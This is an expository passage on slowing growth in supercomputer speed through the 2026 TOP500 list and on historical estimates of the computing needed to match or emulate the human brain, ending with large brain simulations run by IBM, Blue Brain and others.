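The first five programs with reported results beat that target, with gains from 70-fold for a nuclear reactor simulation to 500-fold for WarpX, which models particle accelerators. But much of the improvement came from software. The 500-fold figure compares WarpX with an older program. EXAALT, which simulates damage to materials in reactors, ran 398 times faster. A near-complete rewrite of its central routines accounted for a factor of about 25, measured on a single GPU, which leaves a factor of about 16 for the new hardware.

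Frontier's builders argued that these results met the spirit of the 2008 report. Kogge and Dally answered that Frontier achieved the panel's goals for programs limited by arithmetic but not for those limited by memory or data movement. Their description is better because an average over programs hides how uneven the gains were.

### When growth slowed

The speed record is now growing far more slowly than it did when people made the exaflop forecasts.

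| Period | Linpack record | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1997 to June 2008 | ASCI Red to Roadrunner | 961-fold | 13 months |
| June 2008 to June 2022 | Roadrunner to Frontier | 1,074-fold | 17 months |
| June 2022 to June 2026 | Frontier to LineShine | 2-fold | 48 months |

If the 13-month doubling had continued after 2008, the record in June 2026 would have been about 80 exaflops, 36 times LineShine's score.

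Growth slowed sharply during the middle period, a break that Kogge and Dally date to 2013. In June of that year the Chinese machine Tianhe-2 took first place with 33.86 petaflops. From Roadrunner to Tianhe-2 the record doubled every 12 months, slightly faster than before, and in 2013 the forecasts were still on schedule. From Tianhe-2 to Frontier the record doubled every 21 or 22 months.

Growth had slowed earlier among smaller machines. The speed of the 500th machine on the list grew by 90 per cent a year from 1994 to 2008 and by 55 per cent a year after that, according to TOP500's *China's Tianhe-2 Supercomputer Retains Top Spot* (2014). A few very large machines hid this slowdown in the list's total speed until 2013.

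TOP500's explanations for the slowdown changed as it continued. Feldman (2016), in *China Races Ahead in TOP500 Supercomputer List, Ending US Supremacy*, thought Moore's law had slowed too little to account for it and that the recession was essentially over. The best clue was slower growth in the number of nodes per machine. Extra nodes cost money to buy, connect and power, whereas better chips had come almost free with each generation.

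A year later this could not be the whole explanation, because the list's total was growing more slowly than Moore's law alone would imply. Feldman (2017), in *TOP500 Meanderings*, now suspected that the chips were part of the cause, and he also pointed to electricity. The largest power draw on the list had risen from about 2 megawatts in 2007 to 17.8 in 2017, and a centre that reached the limit of its building had to construct another building or wait for more efficient hardware. Owners were also keeping their machines longer, and the average time a machine spent on the list had tripled since 2008.

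The latest doubling of the record came almost entirely from drawing more power. LineShine is twice as fast as Frontier was in 2022 and draws twice the power, so each operation takes the same energy as it did four years earlier. Other machines have become more efficient, but not by much. The most efficient on the list, a small French system called KAIROS, uses 13.6 picojoules per operation, 29 per cent less than Frontier did in 2022.

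Kogge and Dally don't expect another thousandfold step. They estimated that by 2036, fourteen years after Frontier, the energy of a 64-bit operation might fall from 10 picojoules to 2 or 3. At 10^21 operations per second, the arithmetic alone would then take 2 to 3 gigawatts, and moving data would take more. They thought a thousandfold gain might still be possible on particular scientific problems, through specialised chips, lower precision and using AI in place of some calculations.

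### The list in 2026

Five machines on the November 2026 list sustain an exaflop: LineShine, El Capitan, Frontier, Aurora and JUPITER. LineShine, in Shenzhen, is first at 2.198 exaflops and is the only one without accelerators, but its processors do much of what an accelerator does. Each LX2 chip has 304 cores and eight stacks of memory in its package, and *Extreme-Scale Linear-Scaling Kohn-Sham DFT at 100 Million Atoms* (2026) gives its FP64 peak as 60.3 teraflops, which is higher than that of a Frontier GPU. The cores contain units that multiply small matrices at about four times the speed of their ordinary vector units, according to *Matrix-PIC* (2026). At peak, the chip performs about 120 operations for every 64-bit number it can fetch from its stacked memory, nearly the same ratio as Frontier's GPUs.

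TOP500 reported that the first ten places on its list had not changed since June and that only 27 machines were new, the fewest in any edition. The combined speed of all 500 machines was 19.57 exaflops, up 4.4 per cent in six months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026). At the pre-2008 growth rate, it would have risen by 38 per cent.

This does not mean the world is buying less hardware. Most new computing capacity goes into AI data centres, and five American companies owned an estimated 71 per cent of it at the end of 2025, according to figures TOP500 cited in ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026). Their demand has also made memory and other parts harder for supercomputer centres to get.

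Few of the large AI machines appear on the Top500 list. Entry is voluntary, and some owners run Linpack to test a new machine but never submit the score (The Next Platform, 2025). A company gains little from telling its competitors how much computing it has. Microsoft entered Eagle, a cloud system with Nvidia GPUs that ranks seventh. But the June 2025 list had no machines from xAI or OpenAI, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD supercomputers take gold and silver in latest Top500*.

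Linpack would also badly understate the speed of the newest AI machines, because their chips are slow at 64-bit arithmetic. A data centre with 100,000 of Nvidia's B300 GPUs would have a peak of 1,400 exaflops in FP4 but only 0.125 exaflops in FP64, too little for the top ten. The gap is smaller for SoftBank's CHIE-4, in Japan, which uses an older Nvidia design. It ranked 21st in June 2026 with 0.135 exaflops on Linpack and reached 3.3 exaflops, 24 times as much, on the mixed-precision benchmark.

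Chinese machines are missing as well. China had 167 systems on the list in June 2016 and 18 in November 2026, according to Qazinform's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine tops latest TOP500 global ranking* (2026), while the American total barely changed. *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) describes training a large model of atomic forces on LineShine and a second Chinese exascale computer, which has 5,632 nodes and GPU-type chips and is not in the top ten. In 2016 Feldman doubted that owners were losing interest in reporting their machines, since that would go against human nature.

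The slowdown that began in 2008 and 2013 is nonetheless real. It started before the AI boom and before China stopped submitting its largest machines, and the limits on power and money that caused it still apply to scientific supercomputers. But since about 2022 the list has been a poor measure of how much computing the world's fastest machines can do, especially at the low precision AI uses.

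## How much computing was the human brain thought to need?

To predict from machine speeds when human-level AI would arrive, forecasters needed an estimate of the brain's speed, and their estimates varied enormously. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a study from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, listed published estimates from 10^12 to 10^28 operations per second.

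Part of the disagreement was about what the computer had to achieve. A functional simulation only has to do what the brain does, by any method. An emulation copies the brain's internal workings in detail, on the theory that a faithful copy of the parts will behave like the whole. Emulation takes far more computing, but its programmers need to understand less. They have to know how neurons respond to one another, but not much about how this produces thought.

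### Scaling up from the retina

Functional estimates start from a part of the nervous system that engineers can already imitate. The best known, by the roboticist Moravec (1998) in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, starts from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye.

The retina sends its output through the optic nerve, which has about a million fibres. Each fibre reports edges or movement in one small patch of the image, and the retina gets through about ten images a second. Robot-vision programs did a similar job, and Moravec reckoned that they took about 100 computer instructions for each detection. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina. The estimate follows in three steps:

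Detections: 1,000,000 patches × 10 images per second = 10^7 per second

Retina: 10^7 detections × 100 instructions = 10^9 instructions per second

Brain: 10^9 × 100,000 = 10^14 instructions per second

That is 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. Moravec conceded that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can fire 1,000 finely timed pulses in a second. His estimate assumes very efficient programs that reproduce the combined effect of about a thousand neurons without simulating them individually.

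The last of the three steps is the weakest. Moravec put the retina at 100 million neurons, a thousandth of the brain's total, so scaling by neurons instead of volume would give only 10^12. *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec's look back at his forecasts, describes an earlier version of the calculation that scaled by neurons and came to 10^13. Volume is arguably the better measure, because neurons in the brain have more connections than those in the retina, and connections take up space. But the calculation gives no evidence that a cubic millimetre of brain does as much computing as a cubic millimetre of retina.

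Moravec checked his estimate against chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined moves at a speed equivalent to 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, a thirtieth of the estimate for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one-thirtieth. The check is weak because nobody has measured that efficiency. If the brain did 10^17 operations per second, the efficiency would be about one in 33,000, which is hardly less plausible for an organ that did not evolve to play chess.

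In *The Singularity Is Near*, the futurist Kurzweil (2005) added estimates based on two other brain regions. Lloyd Watts, who builds models of the auditory system, put the computing needed to locate sounds as well as a person does at 10^11 calculations per second. The regions that do this contain at least 0.1 per cent of the brain's neurons, which implies about 10^14 for the whole brain. Researchers at the University of Texas had simulated 10,000 neurons of the cerebellum, a region involved in movement, using 10^8 calculations per second. That is 10,000 per neuron, or 10^15 for the whole brain.

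Kurzweil took the similarity of the three results as support for all of them, then used 10^16 to be safe. The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because all three calculations assume that the engineers' program does everything useful that the tissue does. If such programs typically did a hundredth of the tissue's work, all three estimates would be a hundred times too low and would still agree.

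### Counting neurons, synapses and signals

An estimate can also start from the brain's parts, with no working imitation of any region. A neuron signals by sending a brief electrical pulse, or spike, along a fibre to its synapses, the junctions where it passes signals to other neurons. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, multiplied four numbers:

10^11 neurons × 5,000 synapses each × 100 signals per second × 5 bits per signal = 2.5 × 10^17

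Bostrom rounded this to 10^17 operations per second, in effect counting each bit as one operation. The next table compares his inputs with the lowest and highest in Sandberg and Bostrom's study and Kurzweil's book.

| Factor | Bostrom's value | Lowest | Highest | Effect on Bostrom's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10^11 | 10^10 | 2 × 10^11 | ÷ 10 to × 2 |
| Synapses per neuron | 5,000 | 100 | 20,000 | ÷ 50 to × 4 |
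| Signals per second | 100 | 1 | 1,000 | ÷ 100 to × 10 |
| Operations per signal | 5 | 1 | 1,000 | ÷ 5 to × 200 |

Combining the lowest values gives 10^12 operations per second, and combining the highest gives 4 × 10^21. Most of that range comes from the values for how often neurons fire and how much computing each signal requires.

Bostrom regarded 10^17 as close to an upper limit because large groups of neurons often have to fire together for their signal to stand out from the noise, so a program might replace a whole group with something much simpler. He used Moravec's 10^14 as the lower limit. He argued that the retina was more likely to be unusually hard to simplify than unusually easy, because evolution has probably made basic tasks like detecting edges more efficient than higher thought. The rest of the brain should therefore have at least as much redundancy to remove.

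Kurzweil used a similar count for a more ambitious goal, copying a particular person's knowledge, skills and personality. He assumed 10^14 synapses that could each act once every five milliseconds, or roughly 10^16 events per second. He estimated that simulating the interactions inside a neuron's branches would take about 1,000 calculations per event, for a total of 10^19 calculations per second. Bostrom's numbers give a similar rate of events, 5 × 10^16 per second. The two totals differ because Kurzweil allowed 1,000 operations per event and Bostrom only five.

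In a 2005 postscript, Bostrom also reached about 2 × 10^19, this time by scaling up the Blue Brain project, which planned to simulate 10,000 neurons in detail on a 22.8-teraflop computer. With the 10^11 neurons of his original paper, the same calculation gives 2 × 10^20.

### The whole brain emulation roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom made the most systematic attempt to link the computing needed to simulate a brain to the level of detail simulated. Their study grew out of a May 2007 workshop in Oxford, where specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning and computing discussed what it would take to scan a human brain and run a copy of it as software. At a minimum, a successful copy would show the full range of human behaviour and learning. A better one would resemble the scanned brain more than any other brain and keep most of its memories and skills.

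John Fiala, one of the participants, proposed a scale of detail, which Sandberg and Bostrom adapted into 11 levels. Level 1 consists of high-level modules like those of traditional AI programs, level 2 of the connections between brain regions, and level 11 of quantum effects in and between molecules. The roadmap doesn't estimate the computing needed for these three levels, but the table shows its estimates for the others. The years in the table are the earliest in which a $1 million machine could run a human brain in real time, according to one trend for ordinary computers and another for supercomputers.

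| Level | What the model tracks | Flop/s | Memory (terabytes) | Year (ordinary computers) | Year (supercomputers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 50 | 2023 | 2008 |
| 4 | Individual spikes and changing synapses | 10^18 | 8,000 | 2042 | 2019 |
| 5 | Voltages and currents in each part of a neuron | 10^22 | 10,000 | 2068 | 2033 |
| 6 | + concentrations of signalling chemicals | 10^25 | 10^6 | 2087 | 2044 |
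| 7 | + proteins and gene activity | 10^26 | 10^7 | 2093 | 2048 |
| 8 | + states of protein complexes | 10^27 | 10^8 | 2100 | 2052 |
| 9 | + where in the cell the complexes are | 10^30 | 10^9 | 2119 | 2063 |
| 10 | Individual molecules | 10^43 | 3 × 10^14 | 2201 | 2111 |

Each speed is the number of things to update, times the flop per update, times the updates per second. At level 5, modellers divide the branches of a neuron into short segments, called compartments, and treat each one as a small electrical circuit. With 10,000 compartments per neuron, the brain has 10^15:

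10^15 compartments × 1,000 flop × 10,000 updates per second = 10^22 flop/s

In an informal poll at the workshop, most participants thought an emulation would need a level of detail between 4 and 6. Two were more hopeful about simpler models, and two thought the first emulations might need details from levels 8 and 9. The computing speeds required for levels 4 to 6 span a factor of ten million.

Whole brain emulation depends on what the roadmap calls scale separation, meaning that below some level the details stop affecting behaviour. A programmer can emulate an old computer by tracking its bits and ignoring the electric currents that carry them, because small variations in the currents don't change the bits. But in turbulent fluids, small eddies keep influencing large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that whole brain emulation would be infeasible if the brain were like that at every scale.

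The evidence was mixed on how much detail a brain simulation needs. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich compared several mathematical models of a neuron. The Hodgkin-Huxley equations, which describe the flow of charged atoms through the cell's membrane, took 1,200 flop for each simulated millisecond and reproduced 19 features of real neurons' firing. His own simplified model took 13 flop and reproduced 21. But his comparison ignored the neuron's branches, and other research suggested that these do substantial computing. Neuroscientists had also identified about 200 chemicals involved in changing the strength of synapses, although many might be backups for a few basic functions.

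### Checking the roadmap's arithmetic

Some of the roadmap's figures are inconsistent. At level 4, multiplying the stated 10^15 synapses, 10 flop per update and 1,000 updates per second gives 10^19, ten times the figure in the table. At level 5, the figure of 1,000 flop is for a millisecond of simulated time, but the calculation applies it to every tenth of a millisecond. An appendix gives 1.2 × 10^18 flop/s for nearly the same model, apparently because it treats Izhikevich's 1,200 flop per millisecond as 1,200 flop per second. Using his figure per millisecond gives 1.2 × 10^21 flop/s.

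The choice of algorithm matters even more than these slips. The level 4 estimate assumes that the program updates every synapse 1,000 times a second, whether or not a signal arrives. For simple neuron models, a program can calculate exactly what happens between spikes, so it needs to update a synapse only when a signal arrives. If neurons fire once a second on average, a rate the roadmap uses in a worked example, each synapse needs about one update per second. This reduces the arithmetic for the synapses from 10^19 flop/s to 10^16, the same as Kurzweil's figure for functional simulation.

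The supercomputer dates are about seven years too early for a budget of $1 million. They start from Roadrunner's petaflop in 2008, but Sandberg and Bostrom put Roadrunner's cost at about $100 million. Their formula for supercomputer prices gives 2026 for level 4 and 2041 for level 5.

That formula was also too optimistic. It assumed that flop/s per dollar would rise tenfold every 3.7 years, so a dollar should have bought about 62 gigaflops by 2022. On Frontier, which cost $500 million, a dollar bought 2.2 gigaflops. Between Roadrunner and Frontier, flop/s per dollar rose tenfold every six years, close to the 6.4 years of the roadmap's trend for ordinary computers, so the later column of dates was the better guide.

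Sandberg and Bostrom also calculated that a $1 billion project could reach each level 11 to 19 years sooner, depending on the trend. They concluded that if level 5 was detailed enough, human brain emulation should be possible before mid-century. They warned that, besides computing, emulation would also require a scanner that could resolve details about 5 nanometres across throughout the brain. They thought the hardest problem would be working out from the images how strongly each synapse acts and how each neuron responds.

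### Where the machines fall on the scale

The Radeon HD 4850's speed of one teraflop is a hundredth of Moravec's estimate. A hundred of the cards, costing about $20,000 in 2008, would have matched it in theory. Roadrunner was ten times faster than Moravec's figure but a tenth as fast as the figure Kurzweil preferred for functional simulation. An exaflop machine exceeds all the functional estimates and Bostrom's upper limit, but it has only a ten-thousandth of the speed that the roadmap's table lists for level 5.

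| Operations per second | Estimate | HD 4850 cards, at peak | First supercomputer to sustain it on Linpack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | Moravec; lower limits of Bostrom and Kurzweil | 100 | Blue Gene/L, 2005 |
| 10^15 | Roadmap, level 3 | 1,000 | Roadrunner, 2008 |
| 10^16 | Kurzweil's cautious functional figure | 10,000 | K computer, 2011 |
| 10^17 | Bostrom's upper limit | 100,000 | Summit, 2018 |
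| 10^18 | Roadmap, level 4 | 1 million | Frontier, 2022 |
| 10^19 | Kurzweil, copying a person | 10 million | none by late 2026 |
| 10^22 | Roadmap, level 5 | 10 billion | none by late 2026 |

### Is speed the right measure?

The table treats all operations as equal, although the estimates count different things. Moravec counted computer instructions, Bostrom counted bits, and the roadmap counts flop. Sandberg and Bostrom compared computers rated in both instructions and flop per second and found that the ratio varied at least a hundredfold between machines. That variation is as large as the gap between Moravec's and Kurzweil's estimates.

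Moravec's estimate of 10^14 instructions per second describes a computer that could imitate a brain, which doesn't itself work by executing instructions or multiplying numbers. Such imitation may be an inefficient way to do the brain's job. Moravec put people's own general-purpose calculating ability at less than one instruction per second. Kurzweil pointed out that a single transistor used as an analogue device can multiply two values, while a digital circuit needs thousands of transistors to do the same.

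Joseph Carlsmith (2020) gave a reasonable answer to this objection in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the charitable funder Open Philanthropy. He asked how many flop/s would be enough for a computer to do the same tasks as the brain, given the right software, without assuming that the brain itself performs anything like flop. Such an estimate can be useful even if a different machine could manage with less, but it can't identify the minimum or show how hard the software would be to write.

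Memory is a more practical difficulty. Moravec allowed one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses, or 100 terabytes. This didn't worry him, because computers had always had about one byte of memory for each instruction per second, and Bostrom likewise expected speed to be the bottleneck. The ratio has since fallen to about a hundredth of a byte for each operation per second on Frontier, which has about 10 petabytes of memory for an exaflop. At that ratio, a machine with Moravec's 10^14 operations per second would have about one terabyte, a hundredth of what he thought the brain needed.

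Moving the data may be harder than storing it. Fiala estimated that updating 10^14 synapses 100 times a second would require moving 256,000 terabytes per second. Frontier's GPUs can together read about 122,000 terabytes per second from their memory. By that measure, a brain would need about two Frontiers, although the arithmetic for these updates would use only a small part of one. Carlsmith acknowledged this problem, but his estimates assume that the computer has enough memory and bandwidth to keep its arithmetic units busy. He therefore warned against using them to conclude that any particular machine could match a brain.

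### Has the range narrowed?

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods. He gave most weight to modelling the brain's mechanisms in just enough detail to reproduce its performance on tasks, and found 10^13 to 10^17 flop/s plausible. Overall, he thought it more likely than not that 10^15 flop/s would be enough. He gave less weight to scaling up from the retina or the visual cortex, partly because neuroscientists don't know everything those regions do. Estimates based on some newer neural-network models of retinal cells were higher than Moravec's, but Carlsmith considered them weak evidence.

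His third method sets an upper limit from the brain's energy supply. According to Landauer's principle, a result in physics, erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10^-21 joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most

20 ÷ (3 × 10^-21) ≈ 7 × 10^21 bits per second

If each useful operation erases at least one bit, the brain can't perform more than that many operations per second. Carlsmith put the chance that a computer would need more than 10^21 flop/s at under 10 per cent. The argument isn't conclusive, because a system can in principle compute without erasing bits. Still, level 6 of the roadmap requires 10^25 flop/s, over a thousand times the limit, so most of that arithmetic would describe the brain's chemistry rather than reproduce the computing that the chemistry does.

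The fourth method is based on communication within the brain. Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano, Fall 2019-Spring 2020* records Carlsmith's discussion of it with Christiano, an AI researcher, but Carlsmith did not vet the resulting estimates. The research group AI Impacts made one in 2015 using a supercomputer benchmark that counts how many links in a network a machine can follow each second. It treated every spike that crosses a synapse as one link. With 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses and 0.1 to 2 spikes per second, the brain would follow between 1.8 × 10^13 and 6.4 × 10^14 links per second. The group converted this to roughly 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 flop/s using the ratio of flop/s to links per second in existing supercomputers. The link count bears more directly on the brain than the converted figure, since the ratio reflects how engineers build supercomputers.

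The range of estimates has not narrowed. Bostrom's 1998 limits were a factor of 1,000 apart, and the range Carlsmith found plausible in 2020 spans a factor of 10,000. Carlsmith's central figure of 10^15 lies between Moravec's estimate and Kurzweil's. The estimates for emulation are as uncertain as they were in 2008, because nobody has established which level of detail is enough. More recent writing focuses less on computing speed. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, which relies mainly on a 2025 review of the field, divides emulation into two technical challenges: scanning a brain and "functionalization", or turning the scan into a working model.

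Better anatomy has helped only a little, because the number of neurons, which neuroscientists now put at about 86 billion, was never the main source of uncertainty. Carlsmith found that experts' answers depended heavily on where they placed the burden of proof. Some started from simple models that had worked fairly well and wanted evidence that more detail was necessary, while others assumed the full complexity of the cell mattered until shown that some of it could be left out.

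A complete working model of a simple animal's nervous system would help settle the matter, because researchers could remove details one at a time and see when the behaviour changed. The obvious candidate is the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. Biologists published a map of their connections in 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations.

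## What did brain simulations on supercomputers show?

Between 2006 and 2026, supercomputers went from simulating 10,000 neurons to 86 billion, about as many as a human brain has. The simulated tissue described below produced patterns of electrical activity, some of which resembled recordings from real brains, but none of it could recognise an object, learn a task or control a body.

The projects modelled neurons in two ways. Point-neuron models ignore the cell's shape and use one or two equations to describe the voltage of the whole cell. This is roughly level 4 of Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap. Compartment models, which correspond to level 5, track the voltage in each segment of the cell's branches. The table lists seven of the largest runs. The speeds of the first three assume that each neuron fires once a second on average.

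| Run | Machine | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Times slower than real time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, half a mouse cortex, 2007 | Blue Gene/L | 8 million | 50 billion | point | 10 |
| IBM, rat scale, 2007 | Blue Gene/L | 55 million | 442 billion | point | 9 |
| IBM, cat scale, 2009 | Dawn | 1.6 billion | 8.9 trillion | point | 643 |
| IBM, chip design, 2012 | Sequoia | 530 billion | 137 trillion | point | 1,542 |
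| NEST, 2013 | K computer | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | point | 2,400 |
| Mouse cortex, 2025 | Fugaku | almost 10 million | 26 billion | compartments | 32 |
| CerebroSim, 2026 | LineShine | 86 billion | 100 trillion | point | not stated |

### How the programs work

The first run in the table is a good example because its numbers are small. Dharmendra Modha's group at IBM's Almaden laboratory in California simulated a network the size of one hemisphere of a mouse's cortex, the outer layer of the brain. Modha (2007), in *Towards real-time, mouse-scale cortical simulations*, reported that it ran on 4,096 processors, so each processor held about 2,000 neurons and 12 million synapses. The program advanced in steps of one millisecond. In each step:

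1. Every processor updates the voltage of its neurons from the signals that have reached them. A neuron whose voltage crosses a threshold fires a spike and resets.
2. For each spike, the processor sends a message to the other processors that hold the neuron's targets.
3. A processor that receives the message looks up the synapses involved and adds their effects to the target neurons, after a delay that represents the signal's travel time.
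4. The program adjusts the strength of those synapses. A synapse gets stronger if its signal arrived just before the target fired, and weaker if it arrived just after.

The program updates every neuron at every step, but it updates a synapse only when a spike arrives. If each neuron fires once per second, about 8,000 of the 8 million neurons fire in each millisecond, and they activate 50 million of the 50 billion synapses.

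### Why memory and messages matter as much as flop/s

This leaves little arithmetic. If a neuron takes 13 flop per millisecond, as in Izhikevich's model, and an active synapse takes 10, the roadmap's figure, each processor has to do about 150,000 flop per step. A step took ten milliseconds, so this arithmetic required 15 megaflops, about half a per cent of the processor's 2.8-gigaflop peak. The learning rule adds some arithmetic, but the processors probably spent most of their time exchanging messages and fetching data, because a spike's targets are scattered through memory.

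Memory limits the size of the network. IBM's three brain-scale runs had 16 to 20 bytes of memory per synapse. From the half-mouse run to the cat-scale run, memory increased 144-fold and the number of synapses 176-fold. Modha's *Supercomputing 2007* (November 2007) describes the rat-scale model, which took up the 8 terabytes of memory on a machine with 32,768 processors.

Messages are a problem because they are small and numerous. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, measured this in a simulation of a whole human brain on LineShine. The program ran as about 295,000 processes, each of which had to send spikes to an average of 19,000 others. The average message was 357 bytes, but network links approach full speed only with packets of 4,000 to 8,000 bytes. If sent separately, such messages would use about 4 per cent of a link's capacity.

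The CerebroSim program therefore bundles messages that are going the same way. It also uses the brain's own delays to give messages more time to travel. A spike in this model takes about 75 time steps on average to reach its target, so its message can cross the network at any point in those steps while the processors do other work. Together these methods made the program 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast as a version using standard communication software. Even so, it sustained only 24.4 petaflops, or 1.1 per cent of the nodes' combined peak of about 2,200 petaflops.

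### Blue Brain and PetaVision

IBM also supplied the computer for Blue Brain, a project it launched in 2005 with Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne in Switzerland. According to a list of forecasts on diyhpl.us, the long-term goal was to simulate a complete human brain down to its molecules, and the first milestone, in December 2006, was a simulation of a single column of rat cortex, a cylinder of tissue about half a millimetre wide. The model had about 10,000 neurons and 30 million synapses. It included the neurons' realistic branches and equations for the channels that let charged atoms through the cell membrane. IBM's half-mouse network had 800 times as many neurons, but each one was far simpler.

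Markram's team wanted to reproduce the tissue's electrical activity so that researchers could study what goes wrong in disorders such as autism and Alzheimer's disease. Popular Science's *Rat Brain Modelers Denounce IBM's Cat Brain Simulation as "Shameful and Unethical" Hoax* (2009) called the result a self-organizing slice of rat brain. The slice had no eyes, whiskers or muscles, so researchers had no behaviour to observe.

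Los Alamos chose scale over detail for PetaVision, a model of the human visual system that was among the first programs to run on Roadrunner. In June 2008 the laboratory announced that it had simulated more than a billion visual neurons and trillions of synapses and had reached 1.144 petaflops. That is about 40 per cent of the machine's 32-bit peak, a far higher share than in the other brain simulations, probably because neurons throughout the visual cortex analyse their own patches of the image in much the same way, which makes the computation more regular than in a network with scattered connections.

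Los Alamos researchers believed they could go on to study the whole human visual cortex in real time. Their announcement covered speed and size, and did not report that the model had recognised anything. IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009) nevertheless described Roadrunner, which never drove a car, as the supercomputer that came closest to matching a person's ability to drive in rush-hour traffic.

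### The cat that did not chase the rat

In November 2009 Modha's group announced a simulation on Dawn, a Blue Gene/P supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory with 147,456 processors and 144 terabytes of memory. *The Cat is Out of the Bag* (Ananthanarayanan, Esser and colleagues, 2009) reported a network of 1.6 billion neurons, which IBM said exceeded the scale of a cat's cortex. The paper won a Gordon Bell Prize, and Berkeley Lab, where one co-author worked, announced the award under the headline *First Full-Scale Simulation of Cat-Size Cortex is a Gordon Bell Prize Winner*.

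The network took 643 seconds to simulate one second of activity, compared with nine for the rat-scale network. It was slower partly because IBM had shortened the time step from 1 millisecond to 0.1, so the program had to update every neuron ten times as often. Each processor also had to simulate more than four times as many synapses.

IBM's own account of the results, in Modha (2009), *Archives for 2009*, is fairly modest. When the researchers stimulated part of the network, activity spread through the layers of the cortex in a pattern similar to one seen in animal experiments. The network also alternated between active and quiet periods, as a brain does in sleep. In a film of the simulation, a stimulus shaped like the IBM logo rippled outwards, and Modha warned viewers that the network was not learning the logo. Modha added that the rat-scale and cat-scale simulations did not reproduce animal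 behaviour such as sniffing cheese or chasing rats.

The wiring was partly realistic. It followed statistics from a detailed study of a cat's cortex, and the model included the thalamus, which relays signals to and from the cortex. But the simulated cortex was not yet divided into areas for functions such as vision and movement, and it lacked the long-range connections that link these areas in a real brain.

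In an open letter to IBM's chief technology officer, Markram called the paper a hoax and a scam and accused Modha of "mass deception", according to Scientific American. He said the simulation did not reach even the level of an ant's brain. He objected that it used point neurons, which in his view left out 99.999 per cent of the brain. The Kurzweil Library's *IBM Cat Brain Simulation Dismissed as 'Hoax' by Rival Scientist* (2009) quotes his list of missing features, including the neurons' branches and detailed ion channels. He also called the synapses "totally trivial".

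Modha defended the work by saying that IBM had never claimed to have built a cat's brain. Before the announcement he had said that the simulation was functionally less powerful than one, and IEEE Spectrum reported that he corrected every journalist who interviewed him, telling them it was a "cat-scale" simulation. The group presented it as a scientific instrument and a way to test designs for brain-like chips, which DARPA was paying IBM to develop. A researcher on a rival chip project told the magazine that the computing was impressive, because IBM had spread the work over 147,000 processors so evenly that their loads differed by only 0.3 per cent.

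Markram was right that the comparison with a cat misled people. The number of neurons and synapses determines how much memory a simulation needs, and a random network with the same numbers would have qualified for the same comparison. But it was unfair to call the work a hoax, because IBM had disclosed what kind of neurons it used and said plainly that the network could not think.

His argument also assumed that branches and ion channels were the details that mattered, but nobody knew whether they were. Jim Olds, a neuroscientist at George Mason University, told IEEE Spectrum that Markram treated the neuron as the basic unit, but that the basic unit might equally be something smaller, such as the spines on which synapses sit. Blue Brain's neurons were much more lifelike than IBM's, but they had not produced any behaviour either. The magazine noted that, as of 2009, no one had simulated even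 a fruit fly reacting to a drink of sugar water.

### Two forecasts for about 2019

Both men expected to simulate a whole human brain, or its cortex, within about ten years. Markram told *Seed* magazine in 2008 that he could model a complete human brain on a single machine in ten years or less if computers kept improving at the same rate. He repeated the promise in a 2009 lecture. Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations* reports that the lecture made news around the world.

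Modha's forecast was narrower, and he showed the basis for it. The network on Dawn was about 4.5 per cent of the size of the human cortex. It ran at 1/83 of real time in IBM's example, on a machine with a speed of 0.5 petaflops. If speed and memory needs grow in proportion to the size of the network, a full-size cortex in real time requires:

Speed: 0.5 petaflops × 83 ÷ 0.045 ≈ 920 petaflops

Memory: 144 terabytes ÷ 0.045 = 3,200 terabytes

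IBM rounded these up to an exaflop and 4 petabytes. It concluded from the trend in the TOP500 list that a nearly real-time simulation at human scale might be possible in 2019.

The calculation depends heavily on the slowdown of 83. With the paper's figure of 643, it gives about 7 exaflops, more than three times the speed of any machine on the TOP500 list in late 2026. It also assumes that a computer with twice the flop/s will run the network twice as fast, which is doubtful for a program that uses so little of its processors' arithmetic capacity. A supercomputer, Frontier, reached an exaflop in 2022, three years after IBM's date, and it has more than twice the 4 petabytes of memory needed.

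### Sequoia, K and the Human Brain Project

IBM passed the number of synapses in a human brain much sooner, by making its neurons even simpler. In 2012 the group used Sequoia, another Lawrence Livermore machine, to simulate 530 billion neurons and 137 trillion synapses. *10^14* (Wong, Preissl and colleagues, 2012) reports a run of half a second of simulated time. The simulation was 1,542 times slower than real time, so the run would have taken about 13 minutes. The network had six times as many neurons as a human brain, but only about 260 synapses per neuron, compared with thousands in a real brain.

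This time IBM stated at the outset that it had not built a biologically realistic simulation of the brain. The simulated neurons were those of TrueNorth, a low-power chip that the company was designing. Sequoia simulated two billion of the chip's cores, connected according to a map of a macaque monkey's brain, to test whether the design would work at that scale.

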